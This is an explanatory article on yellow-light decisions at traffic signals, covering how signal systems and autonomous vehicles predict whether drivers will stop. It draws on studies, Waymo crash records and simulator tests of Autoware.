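Cities are installing the equipment before they know how it affects safety. Kurrant's *City Of Manchester Activates Smart Traffic Signals* (2026) reports that Manchester, New Hampshire, had connected-vehicle equipment and adaptive detection working at 22 downtown intersections by August 2026. One of the city's goals is to reduce crashes caused by red-light running. Systems that predict individual road users' movements are at an earlier stage. On December 1, 2026, UCLA's *Stopping road collisions before they happen* announced a three-year, $5.7 million federal contract for a prototype that would use AI to anticipate crashes, warn people and adjust signals in emergencies. The team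 will test it on a closed course before real intersections, and aims to reduce collisions by 10 to 25 percent.

### How the signal changes the drivers it predicts

A model trained on drivers' responses to one set of signals may become less accurate if the agency then adds flashers, changes the timing or sends messages, because drivers may respond differently.

At many Chinese signals, a flashing green precedes the yellow, and prediction can begin then. Researchers in Shanghai recorded 1,459 trajectories at five such intersections, three with a limit of 80 km/h and two with 50 km/h. The best predictors of the decision included the type of vehicle and its speed and distance when the green began to flash. A car at 80 km/h travels 67 m during the 3-second flashing green, so a model that uses only data from the yellow onward would miss the period in which many drivers probably decide. All five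 intersections had a flashing green, so the study can't show whether it makes drivers' choices safer.

Signals can also change drivers' speed. McMurray (2026), in *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights*, describes signals in Albuquerque and Portland, Oregon, that stay red until a vehicle approaches and turn green much earlier for drivers within the speed limit. A Portland official reported that the average speed at the first intersection tested there fell from 39 to 30 mph. With a 1-second reaction time and braking at 3 m/s², the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from 68 to 43 m. A predictor trained on the faster traffic would have few examples of cars approaching so slowly.

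A predictor's alarms can also become less reliable when the system succeeds in reducing violations. If green extension reduced violations by 82 percent, as in the D-CS study, the 10 violators per 1,000 drivers in the earlier example would become 1.8. With the same detector, the share of correct alarms would then fall from 15 to about 3 percent.

Drivers may also learn to exploit a longer clearance time, which is partly why agencies are reluctant to lengthen the all-red in every cycle. An extension that appears only occasionally is harder to rely on. North Carolina found little sign of adaptation in the first 12 months at its pilot sites, though drivers who pass the same signal for years might still learn to exploit the extension.

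Phoenix has run longer tests of changed timing. The Center for Applied Transportation Sciences' *Investigating Road User's Compliance of Yellow and Clearance Time Intervals* describes before-and-after studies at 12 intersections, then at 15 more over 16 months. The later study compares yellow times from ITE's 2020 guidelines with those from McGee and colleagues' guidelines, and changes the all-red interval both alone and together with the yellow. Testing the changes separately should show which affects red-light running.

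### What an operator should monitor

In the Bellevue pilot, staff assess separately whether the sensors detected a road user correctly and whether the signal then acted correctly. They compare signal logs with the system's requests and check them against video. An all-red extension needs both checks because a detector can measure a car's speed accurately and still send its request too late for the controller to use.

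To measure how often the predictor misses late entries, the operator should count every car that enters on red after the normal all-red would have ended, and record how many received an extension. Simpson cites an estimate that about 20 percent of violators enter after the first second of red. At three violations a day, that is about 18 late entries a month. A predictor that catches 80 percent of them would miss about four, and one that has declined to 60 percent would miss about seven. These numbers are too small for one month's count to reliably distinguish the two, so the operator has to pool several months or several similar intersections.

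An operator can measure false alarms in all-red extensions by counting the extensions in which no car entered on red and adding up the lost seconds. False alarms are harder to measure for warnings, because when a driver stops after one, the operator can't tell from the record whether the driver would have stopped anyway. Running the predictor for a few weeks before switching on the warnings would give a false-alarm rate for drivers the warnings hadn't influenced, but it wouldn't show how that rate changes once drivers get used to them.

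To detect drift, the operator should compare approach speeds, the share of trucks and the number of alarms per hour with the period used to build the model. These measures provide far more data than violations do, so changes in them will show up sooner. The operator should also test the predictor again after any change in signal timing, speed limit or enforcement. Existing loops and signal logs can supply much of this information. The Caltrans researchers used such data to build a website that reports violations and conflicts for each intersection.

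**Detector faults.** If the same loop triggers extensions and counts violations, a broken loop can make the system look perfect, because it neither raises alarms nor records the violations it missed. North Carolina's controller switches the signal to flashing operation if the detection system sticks or produces no alarm for 24 hours. Working detectors can also produce false records. In the D-CS study, cars that stopped just past the line could look like red-light running, as could headlights sweeping across the camera's detection zone at night, so the researchers checked these events on video.

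## How an autonomous vehicle anticipates other drivers at yellow

A traffic signal can guard against a wrong prediction by holding everyone at red for another second, but an autonomous vehicle that predicts wrongly can end up in another car's path. Another driver's choice at yellow matters mainly when the autonomous vehicle is following a car that may brake, waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, or has just gotten a green light while a car on the cross street may still come through.

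Following another car is the simplest of these cases, because both vehicles face the same signal. Suppose both are travelling at 60 km/h, with the autonomous vehicle 25 m behind. If the driver in front brakes and the autonomous vehicle brakes equally hard half a second later, the gap shrinks by 8.3 m and the vehicles don't collide. Predicting that the driver will stop would let the autonomous vehicle slow down earlier and brake more gently. A "go" prediction is a poor reason to close the gap, since nearly a third of the Karlsruhe network's "go" predictions for new drivers were wrong.

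### Turning left in front of an oncoming car

Suppose an autonomous vehicle has entered the intersection on green and is waiting to turn left when the light turns yellow for both directions. An oncoming car is 40 m from its stop line and travelling at 60 km/h, so at that speed it would reach the line in 2.4 seconds. The autonomous vehicle needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and the two paths cross 10 m beyond the oncoming car's stop line.

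If the autonomous vehicle starts its turn when the light turns yellow and the oncoming driver keeps going, the oncoming car reaches the crossing point after 3 seconds, while the autonomous vehicle is still in the oncoming lane. With a 4-second yellow and a permissive law, the oncoming driver has done nothing wrong. The autonomous vehicle therefore has to wait until it detects that the oncoming car is braking.

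Before turning, the autonomous vehicle has to compare the oncoming car's measured braking with the deceleration that car needs at that moment to stop at the line. It can turn only if the measured braking is at least as large as the required deceleration and stays so. As calculated earlier, a driver who takes a second to react must then brake at 6.0 m/s² to stop at the line. If this driver brakes at only 3 m/s², half a second later the car has slowed from 16.7 to 15.2 m/s, which a radar can measure easily, but it is now 15.4 m from the line and would need 7.5 m/s² to stop. If the braking stays the same, the car will cross the line at 42 km/h.

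Waiting has little downside here. The oncoming car passes about 3.3 seconds after the onset of yellow, and the autonomous vehicle clears the lane at 7.3 seconds. With the 1.25-second all-red from the earlier example, the cross street gets its green at 5.25 seconds. Drivers waiting there need about another 4 seconds to reach the nearest point where they could hit anyone, which is about 2 seconds after the autonomous vehicle has cleared the lane.

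A second oncoming car, 100 m from the line at the onset of yellow, is harder to judge. It would reach the line after 6 seconds, two seconds into the red, and the crossing point after 6.6 seconds, when the autonomous vehicle is still turning. Nearly every driver would stop from there. But a driver who brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs only 46 m to stop, and so can hold full speed for 3.2 seconds before braking. The autonomous vehicle would set off at 3.3 seconds, just after a late but law-abiding driver starts to brake and before the braking is measurable. It can either rely on a prediction that the driver will stop or wait a few tenths of a second for evidence of braking.

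### When the other driver's light is out of sight

The calculation assumed that the oncoming driver also had a yellow. An autonomous vehicle usually can't check this, because the oncoming driver's signal faces away from it. Its own yellow is good evidence that the oncoming driver has one too, since the signals for both directions of a road often change together, but at some intersections one direction's green ends before the other's.

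In what traffic engineers call the yellow trap, a driver waiting to turn left sees the light go yellow, assumes that oncoming traffic has a yellow too, and turns as the light goes red. But the oncoming light is still green, so drivers facing it have no reason to slow down. The national manual allows signal timing that creates this trap only where a sign warns that oncoming traffic has, or may have, an extended green. The trap can also arise when an approaching emergency vehicle interrupts the normal signal sequence.

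In the example, the car 100 m away would now drive through at full speed. If the autonomous vehicle assumed that the other driver's light had turned yellow along with its own, a stop-or-go model would predict "stop" with great confidence, because almost everyone stops from that distance at a yellow. The prediction would be wrong even if the model were excellent and well calibrated, because the other driver has no yellow to respond to.

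The mistake becomes apparent from the other car's motion, but slowly. At 3.3 seconds, when the autonomous vehicle plans to set off, the other car is 45 m from its stop line and moving exactly like one whose driver is about to brake. At 4.5 seconds it is 25 m away and would have to brake at 5.6 m/s² to stop. By then its driver clearly either has a green or is ignoring a red, which makes little difference to the turning vehicle.

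Other clues could help sooner. A map could record where the two directions' greens end at different times, and a camera could read the warning sign. If one oncoming car is braking for the light, the car in the lane beside it probably has the same light. A connected signal could remove the doubt by broadcasting the colour shown to every approach, but only at intersections with the equipment. Road agencies can also remove the trap by ending both directions' greens together, or by giving left-turning drivers a flashing yellow arrow that continues as long as oncoming traffic has a green. Otherwise, the safe course for a turning vehicle is to assume that an oncoming car that isn't braking will keep going.

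### Entering on a fresh green

When an autonomous vehicle's own light turns green, it can assume that the cross street has a red, so it only has to predict whether each approaching driver will obey it. Suppose a car on the cross street is 30 m from its stop line and travelling at 20 m/s. Stopping in time would require braking at 6.7 m/s², even with no reaction time. A driver who had seen the red and meant to stop would very likely have braked sooner, so the vehicle can predict a violation from speed and distance alone.

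An autonomous vehicle can also use a later warning than a human driver. The MIT detector was more accurate one second ahead than two, but one second was too short for most human drivers to react. An autonomous vehicle that has just pulled away and is moving at 4 m/s needs about 0.7 seconds to stop when braking at 6 m/s². If its computer responds within 0.3 seconds, it can wait for the more accurate one-second prediction.

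False alarms also do less harm, at least while the vehicle is stopped at the line. If it waits an extra second because a car on the cross street is braking late, its passengers may not notice. A false alarm is more serious once the vehicle is crossing, since stopping there could leave it in the path of the car it was trying to avoid.

### Two early designs

A turning vehicle has to predict where the other car will be over the next few seconds, so researchers have built forecasts that take the signal into account. In an early example, *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles*, University of Michigan engineers Oh and Peng used recordings from 50 cars that passed one intersection in Ann Arbor over 27 months. The signal there broadcast its state by radio, so they could match about 500,000 moments of driving to the colour of the light.

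Their recurrent network receives two seconds of a car's speed and distance from the light, the motion of the car ahead, the time of day, the signal's colour and how long it has shown that colour. It predicts the driver's next acceleration and builds up the car's path in steps of 0.2 seconds, much as the Karlsruhe model does. The main novelty was also giving the network the signal's future colours at every step, which assumed that the signal would transmit them by radio.

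To measure how much this helped, Oh and Peng trained versions without the signal, without the car ahead and without either. These are the average position errors, in metres, when the light changed during the forecast:

| Light during the forecast | Test cases | Signal and car ahead | Signal only | Car ahead only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green to yellow (5 s) | 68 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 0.82 |
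| Yellow to red (5 s) | 81 | 1.18 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Green to yellow to red (15 s) | 32 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.11 | 32.40 |

The version given only the signal performed best or tied for best in every row. The researchers think that information about the car ahead hurt performance because a second network had to forecast that car, and the network's errors carried over. In the yellow-to-red cases, the full version did worse than the one given information about the car ahead but not the signal.

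The large improvement in the last row comes more from knowing what the light will do than from better predicting the driver's decision. Without information about when a green will end, a network may predict that a car will drive through the intersection when it actually stops. Once the yellow has begun, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the driver, and adding signal information reduced the error only from 1.01 to 0.69 m. The 15-second forecast also assumes that the signal's timing is set that far ahead, which isn't true of systems like D-CS that extend the green for approaching cars. But the length of the yellow is fixed, so any connected signal could broadcast how much of it remains.

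In one recorded approach at yellow, the model's most likely forecast was a stop, but the driver crossed after the light had turned red. Oh and Peng therefore built another version that gives probabilities for two possible accelerations at each step. When many random paths are drawn from it, some stop and some go. A single forecast took less than 10 milliseconds on a laptop, while 1,000 random paths took 5 to 10 seconds, longer than most yellows. Parallel computing would shorten that considerably.

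A second Michigan design keeps the decision and the path separate. Yang, Zhang and Liu (2021), in *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections*, first estimate whether the driver intends to stop, using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Three quantities influence the intention: the time since the onset of yellow, the time to the stop line, and the speed relative to the car ahead. Two others reveal it, namely the car's speed and its acceleration. The network multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

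P(go | everything observed) ∝ P(go | situation) × P(speed | go) × P(acceleration | go)

As in Hoehener and colleagues' model, the probability changes with each new measurement, here every tenth of a second.

Rooftop cameras along Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles recorded the data, which covers 361 approaches during a yellow. The network was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a simple rule that predicts "go" whenever the car can still reach the line before red. The rule was wrong about some drivers who could have gone but chose to stop.

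These percentages are based on a separate prediction for every tenth of a second, so a 4-second yellow gives 40 predictions for one car. The later ones are easy because the car is already braking hard or nearly at the line. Accuracy rose as the yellow went on, so it must have been below 91 percent at the start. The early predictions are the most useful to a vehicle waiting to turn left.

The labels also misclassify the most dangerous drivers. Yang and colleagues labelled an approach "stop" if the car was still more than a certain distance from the line when the yellow ended. A driver who was beyond that distance and then ran the red would be labelled "stop", and the network would be scored as correct for predicting a stop.

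To predict a driver's path, the framework models the driver as trading off goals such as keeping close to the speed limit, avoiding hard acceleration and leaving a gap to the car ahead. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights for these goals that best fit recorded driving, with one set for stopping and one for going. The predicted path is the one that best meets the weighted goals. As the driver approaches the light, the program also tries different balances between efficiency and smoothness, and keeps the one whose path best matches what the driver has done so far.

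This last step partly makes up for having no profile of how a stranger usually behaves at yellow lights, because a few seconds of watching can show whether the driver is braking late today. In a test on 60 approaches, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.85 m over three seconds, compared with 1.75 m for forecasts that assumed constant speed and direction.

Two of the published examples show why a turning vehicle shouldn't act on the first sign of braking. In one, the driver slowed at the start of the yellow, then accelerated and went through, and the prediction switched from "stop" to "go" during the approach. If an autonomous vehicle had turned left as soon as "stop" became more likely, it would have been in that driver's path. In the other, the driver sped up at first, then realised that the light would turn red too soon and braked.

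### Crashes at intersections

Road records are a better test of safety than forecast accuracy, because a forecast can be accurate to within a metre without making a vehicle any safer. The largest records come from Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The company's summary, *New Study*, reports 96 percent fewer intersection crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo attributes this largely to the software's "ability to detect and appropriately respond to vehicles running a red light".

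The 96 percent reduction has held as the fleet has grown. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced an update covering more than 220 million miles, through March 2026. Over that distance, Waymo counts 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 340 for human drivers. Chance variation in a count of 13 would allow a reduction of anywhere from about 93 to 98 percent. For crashes in which an airbag inflated, the count is 11 against 206, and a version of the same table that covers more driving lists 12 against 241, both reductions of 95 percent.

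*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller difference. It used crash reports from about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's vehicles had 0.46 T-bone and angle crashes per million miles, 61 percent fewer than the 1.18 for human drivers in the same areas (confidence interval 41 to 74 percent).

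The most likely explanation for the gap is crash severity, since the institute's count includes crashes that only damaged the cars. Waymo's vehicles seem to avoid nearly all the hard collisions at intersections but a smaller share of the light ones. Empty vehicles could also contribute, since Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in their crashes had nobody inside to injure. But airbags can inflate in an empty car, and crashes that inflated an airbag also fell by 95 percent. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but this matters less, because its reduction would still be about 94 percent without the adjustment.

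The results also come from only one company, Waymo. T-bone crashes made up 11 of its 64 reportable driverless crashes, compared with 12 of 41 at Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

### Prediction or quick reactions?

Waymo's comparison covers all intersection crashes between vehicles, regardless of who was at fault or whether there was a signal. An autonomous vehicle that never ran a red or misjudged a turn would have fewer of these crashes even if it ignored other drivers completely. If one driver causes each two-vehicle crash, the average driver causes half of the crashes they are in, so a vehicle that avoided all its own mistakes would still have about 170 of the 340 expected crashes. Waymo had 13. Even if other drivers caused all 13, its vehicles avoided more than 90 percent of the crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused.

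This supports Waymo's view that its vehicles respond well to drivers who break the rules, but it doesn't show that the vehicles predict those drivers' decisions. A vehicle could get the same result by looking in every direction at once and braking within a fraction of a second, or by entering intersections slowly. A developer could separate these explanations by replaying the same encounters in simulation with only the prediction switched off.

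*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared 576 driverless crashes from all American operators with a national sample of human-driven crashes. When two vehicles going straight on crossing roads collided, the driverless vehicle was already stationary in 20 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for human drivers. When one vehicle turned into the other's path, the figures were 42 percent and 5 percent. Some of these vehicles may have been waiting for another reason, but the pattern fits a vehicle that detects the danger and stops but is still hit. Stopping this way requires fast detection and hard braking, but doesn't require forecasting the other driver's decision from the onset of yellow.

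For left turns, however, Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. With a stricter definition of "driverless" that leaves almost only Waymo vehicles, the range was 0.09 to 0.32. Combining that range with the institute's finding that Waymo's overall crash rate is 68 percent lower than human drivers' would put its rate of these crashes about 90 to 97 percent lower. This estimate is rough because the two studies chose their human drivers and their crashes differently.

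In Jang's study, a language model sorted the crashes into types using the operators' written descriptions, and the federal data offered no way to check its accuracy for this type. Misclassification could explain the difference only if the model missed more than half of these crashes. But a vehicle that waits for every oncoming car to pass or brake would also have few such crashes without predicting what the other driver will do, and so would a fleet whose routes avoid difficult left turns.

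### Collisions with drivers who ran the red

The remaining crashes often involve drivers whose behavior no yellow-light model could have predicted. In most crashes involving Waymo's vehicles, the vehicle is following the rules and a human driver is breaking them, for example by speeding or running a red light, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.

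On November 3, 2023, at about 10:40 p.m., a Waymo vehicle with passengers entered the intersection of Folsom and 11th Streets in San Francisco on a green light, with another car beside it. A driver fleeing the California Highway Patrol ran the red light and struck both vehicles, then hit two pedestrians on the pavement, one of whom suffered major injuries. Nobody in the Waymo vehicle was hurt. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, compiled this account from Waymo's federal report and local news. The fleeing driver wasn't deciding whether to stop for a yellow, so only the car's speed and failure to brake could have given a warning.

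The autonomous vehicle also needs a clear view of the other car. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation*, a 2025 paper on roadside sensors, describes a crash in which a car in the next lane hid a red-light runner from a Waymo vehicle until it was too late. If a car at 20 m/s comes into view 15 m before the paths cross, the autonomous vehicle has 0.75 seconds to respond. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 1.25 seconds to stop from 10 m/s and about 0.6 seconds from 5 m/s. Entering slowly when something blocks the view therefore helps more than a better model of the hidden driver.

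The paper's remedy is to send the vehicle data from sensors at the intersection. The researchers recreated the situation in the CARLA simulator but kept the autonomous vehicle stopped at the line while the other car ran the red light, so their test can show whether the data would have alerted the vehicle to the other car, but not whether the vehicle would have avoided it.

Seeing the other car in time to react doesn't always prevent a crash. In Los Angeles in September 2026, a speeding SUV crossed an intersection and three lanes of traffic towards a Waymo vehicle, which had begun to slow to let it pass. The SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight, according to the federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The report doesn't mention a red light.

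## The autonomous vehicle's own choice at yellow and the driver behind it

A driver following an autonomous vehicle towards a yellow light has to guess whether it will stop. The driver bases that guess on years of following other people, so it is most likely to be wrong when the vehicle does something lawful that few people would do.

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and is 35 m from the stop line when a 4-second yellow begins. It is 2.5 seconds from the line, at the near edge of the indecision zone, where about nine drivers in ten go. A person who takes a second to react would have to brake at 4.6 m/s² to stop. A computer that responds in 0.3 seconds needs only 3.1 m/s², roughly what engineers treat as comfortable. The vehicle can therefore stop smoothly from a point where few human drivers would try to stop.

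A human driver following 12 m behind the autonomous vehicle at the same speed could also reach the line before red, and may well be planning to. If that driver starts braking one second after the vehicle does, a deceleration of 3.3 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. If the driver takes two seconds to react, because they were watching the light or checking the cross street, they need 6.5 m/s², which is an emergency stop. A driver who had sped up to make the light would have to brake even harder.

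### Rules that leave out the driver behind

Safety rules for autonomous vehicles usually make the follower responsible for avoiding a rear-end collision. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulator tests on the principle that each vehicle is responsible for avoiding the first vehicle ahead and the first one that may cross its path. At a traffic light, a vehicle may go if it can reach the intersection before the yellow ends, leave it before the all-red ends, and still stop behind any stationary car on the far side. Otherwise it must be able to stop before the line. The vehicle in the example can do either. If the intersection is 20 m across, the vehicle leaves it 4.3 seconds after the yellow begins, before a 1-second all-red ends.

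According to Autoware's *Traffic Light*, a vehicle running this open-source driving program always stops for a yellow if it is below a set speed. Above that speed, it stops whenever it can do so within its limits on braking and jerk, even if it could also get through. It goes only if it can't stop within those limits but can reach the line during the yellow. If it can do neither, it makes an emergency stop and ignores the limits. The rule doesn't mention a vehicle behind, and the developers leave decisions that depend on traffic conditions to future work.

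An emergency stop is the worst case for the driver behind, but an autonomous vehicle's quick reactions make it less common. In the first section's example, a driver at 20 m/s with a 4-second yellow had a dilemma zone from 80 to 86.7 m. A vehicle that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs only 72.7 m to stop, so it has no dilemma zone there. Between 72.7 and 80 m it can either stop or go, and Autoware's rule always makes it stop. Faster reactions therefore remove some emergency stops but lengthen the stretch of road where a vehicle following this rule stops and a human driver might not. Autoware loses some of its reaction-time advantage because it waits for a change of colour to persist for a set time before acting on it.

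### What a vehicle would learn from people

An autonomous vehicle that made the same choices as human drivers would surprise the drivers behind it less, but some of those choices are illegal. A vehicle that exactly reproduced the behavior of drivers in the Minneapolis loop data would run about 80 red lights for every 10,000 stop-or-go decisions.

Matching how often people go at yellow doesn't control how often a vehicle runs the red. Two of the four simulator drivers in Qin and colleagues' study each went in exactly half of their approaches, yet they ran the red at very different rates. A developer who trains a vehicle on human decisions therefore needs a separate limit on how late it may enter the intersection.

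A self-driving car that lawfully enters an intersection on yellow can still surprise another driver. In 2017, a self-driving Uber was crossing an intersection in Tempe, Arizona, on yellow at 38 mph, just under the speed limit, when a Honda turning left drove into it. The Uber hit a traffic pole and rolled onto its side, though nobody was seriously hurt. According to Business Insider's *Police*, traffic was queued in the first two lanes, and the Honda's driver thought the third was empty. A witness said the Uber accelerated to beat the light, which Uber denied. Uber's cars were programmed to keep their speed through a yellow whenever they had time to get through. That rule didn't account for a driver who couldn't see the car coming. A human driver might have slowed down beside the queues.

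American regulators have also asked for more than entering the intersection before the light turns red. In 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. One fault, Electrek (2023) reported, was entering on a steady yellow "without due caution". According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the agency requested the recall, and Tesla agreed to it without accepting the agency's analysis. Entering on yellow is lawful in most states, so the agency seems to have objected to the system's judgement rather than to a broken rule.

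### The Michigan test

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, published in October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the driving software Autoware in 14 kinds of driving situation, using a simulated copy of the university's test track. To test its choices at yellow, they had the vehicle approach a traffic light at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and turned the light yellow for 4 seconds. They ran this test three times from each of 40 starting distances and reported 119 runs.

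Autoware stopped in 98 runs and went in 21. It stopped whenever the vehicle was at least 1.93 seconds from the line when the light turned yellow, and went whenever it was at most 1.64 seconds away. Its decision therefore changed from going to stopping somewhere between 8.2 and 9.7 m from the line. No run ended in a collision, and the researchers classed every decision as normal.

That result is less informative than it sounds. A stop counted as normal if it required braking at less than 3 m/s², which at 5 m/s includes any stop from 0.83 seconds or more before the line. A pass counted as normal if the vehicle could reach the line during the yellow by accelerating at no more than 0.5 m/s², which includes any pass from up to 4.8 seconds away. Between those times, both choices were normal, so a vehicle choosing at random 3 seconds from the line would have scored just as well.

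The researchers judged the start of braking more finely, by the constant deceleration that would stop the vehicle at the line from that point:

| Category | Required deceleration when braking began | Time to the line at 5 m/s | Autoware's stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | above 3.9 m/s² | under 0.64 s | 0 |
| Assertive | 3.0 to 3.9 m/s² | 0.64 to 0.83 s | 0 |
| Normal | 2.2 to 3.0 m/s² | 0.83 to 1.14 s | 0 |
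| Conservative | 1.0 to 2.2 m/s² | 1.14 to 2.5 s | 18 |
| Ultra-conservative | below 1.0 m/s² | over 2.5 s | 80 |

The boundaries at 3.9, 3.0 and 2.2 m/s² are the 85th, 50th and 15th percentiles of the decelerations that Gates and colleagues measured in 2007 among drivers stopping for a yellow. All 98 of Autoware's stops began when the required deceleration was below 2.2 m/s², which is less than about 85 percent of those drivers used. In 82 percent of the stops it was also below 1.0 m/s², but the researchers chose that boundary themselves, so it can't be used to estimate how many people brake that early.

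Speed also limits the comparison. Drivers on ordinary roads were probably going much faster than 18 km/h, and at 18 km/h even a stop from 1.93 seconds takes only 1.3 m/s². People driving that slowly might also stop from that close. When the light changed far ahead, Autoware began braking about 25 m before the line, at roughly 0.5 m/s². A follower might find this irritating but could easily respond to such gentle braking. The surprise in the 50 km/h example came from the decision to stop at all, and the Michigan test provides no evidence about that decision at ordinary speeds.

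It also didn't include a following vehicle. The criterion for passing was the absence of collisions, but Autoware was alone on the road and had no other road user to hit. Every stop ended past the stop line, by 0.37 to 1.61 m. The researchers treated up to 1.2 m as normal because a crosswalk usually begins at least that far beyond the line, but 25 stops went farther.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had identified the missing question in an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, where they wrote that an assessment must consider whether hard braking could make a following vehicle crash into the autonomous one. Similar crashes happened in six runs of the 2026 roundabout test. Autoware went ahead of a vehicle that was trying to merge, then braked almost to a standstill just past the point where their paths met, and the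 other vehicle hit it from behind. Average deceleration didn't consistently reveal the problem, since braking that looked adequate or even cautious by that measure still ended in a crash.

These results don't apply to commercial robotaxis. Autoware failed in eight of the 14 situations, and its simulated crash rate was about 1,000 times that of an average human driver.

### Rear-end crashes on real roads

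Waymo's vehicles have a far better record, but other drivers do run into the back of them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, all serious enough to injure someone or inflate an airbag. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle struck the Waymo from behind:

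| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

None of these counts isolates yellow-light crashes. The 24 include crashes at stop signs, and a Waymo that had been waiting at a red light for 20 seconds wasn't hit because of its decision at yellow. Some of the 13 moving vehicles, though, may have been braking for a yellow. Between zero and about three dozen of the crashes could have begun with a stop at a yellow light.

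The article found that when Waymo's vehicles made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. Two rear-end crashes may have followed phantom braking, or braking for a hazard that isn't there. In one, the vehicle had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. These crashes resemble the unexpected stop at yellow, although neither report mentions a signal change. Rear-end crashes at intersections also happen without a yellow light. BloombergNEF's *It's No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can't Hear You* describes two Waymo prototypes that other vehicles hit from behind at the same Californian intersection within a month in 2016. Both had stopped to yield before turning right.

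An investigator would need to know when the light changed, the Waymo's speed and distance from the line at that moment, and when and how hard it braked to isolate the yellow-light crashes. The following driver's speed and gap would help show whether that driver could have gone through too. The crash count would still mean little without the number of yellow-light stops that ended safely, and the same figures for human-driven cars at the same lights.

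Researchers can extract part of this from existing recordings. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) selects short segments in which an autonomous vehicle approaches a light at speed and stops close to the stop line. Requiring the vehicle to stop close to the line excludes those that stopped behind another car. If researchers added when the light turned yellow and the trajectory of the car behind, they could measure how hard followers had to brake. Hard braking is much more common than crashing, so studying it would need far less driving than studying crashes.

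### Late entries and lights the vehicle misread

People have also made the opposite complaint about Waymo's vehicles. In October 2025, the actress Mikayla Petrilla posted a seven-second video from inside a Waymo as it went through a changing light in California. The Daily Dot's *You just ran the light!* reports that the light turned yellow when the car was well short of the intersection, and that the car kept its speed instead of stopping. The article calls this running a red light, but it also says the light turned red before the car was halfway across, so the car could have entered on either late yellow or red. Viewers argued over which it was, and one wrote that the car should have slowed down even if going was legal.

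The video doesn't establish whether there was a violation, because the car's position when the light turned red is unknown. If the distance given in the article is correct, the car chose to go when it could easily have stopped, and a driver behind it might have been less surprised than the passengers were.

In May 2026, a driver in Dallas filmed a Waymo entering the intersection of Irving Boulevard and Inwood Road against a red light and crossing through moving traffic, according to Dallas Express' *Waymo Self-Driving Car Red Light Violation Caught On Camera In Dallas* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The witness told FOX 4 that the car had kept edging forward as though it didn't know what to do (*Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*). Waymo said the signal looked "heavily dimmed" from the car's turning lane. If so, the car failed to perceive the signal correctly, and better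 timing at yellow would not have prevented the violation.

Software also needs a rule for lights it can't detect reliably. Autoware goes if it has never detected the signal, but stops if it detected the signal and then lost it. Intersections under manual control are a separate problem, and a Waymo recall in November 2026 partly concerned them, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

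### Human-like timing or strict caution

The argument for human-like timing is based on how the car's driving affects other road users. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Waymo director says the company has been making its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He wasn't talking about yellow lights in particular, but the reasoning applies to them.

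Most drivers who are at least three seconds from the line stop, according to ITS International's *Your Entering the Dilemma Zone* (2024). An autonomous vehicle that continued when less than three seconds away, and otherwise stopped, would behave roughly as the drivers behind it expect. When it continued at a steady speed, it would reach the line before red wherever the yellow lasts longer than three seconds. Current systems can be hard to predict even from the driver's seat, and the driver behind has less information. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* tells owners never to assume when the car will stop or continue, and warns that its behaviour may appear inconsistent.

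There are two good arguments for strict caution. First, a vehicle that goes when it shouldn't endangers cross traffic and pedestrians, and a side impact is usually worse than a rear-end one. (Rear-end crashes can still kill. In one of the 48, a motorcyclist hit a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died.) Second, going safely depends on knowing how long the yellow lasts, while stopping doesn't. Suppose a vehicle at 50 km/h is 50 m from the line when the light turns yellow, and its software assumes a 4-second yellow. If the yellow actually lasts 3 seconds, a rule like Uber's would have the vehicle enter the intersection 0.6 seconds after the light turns red.

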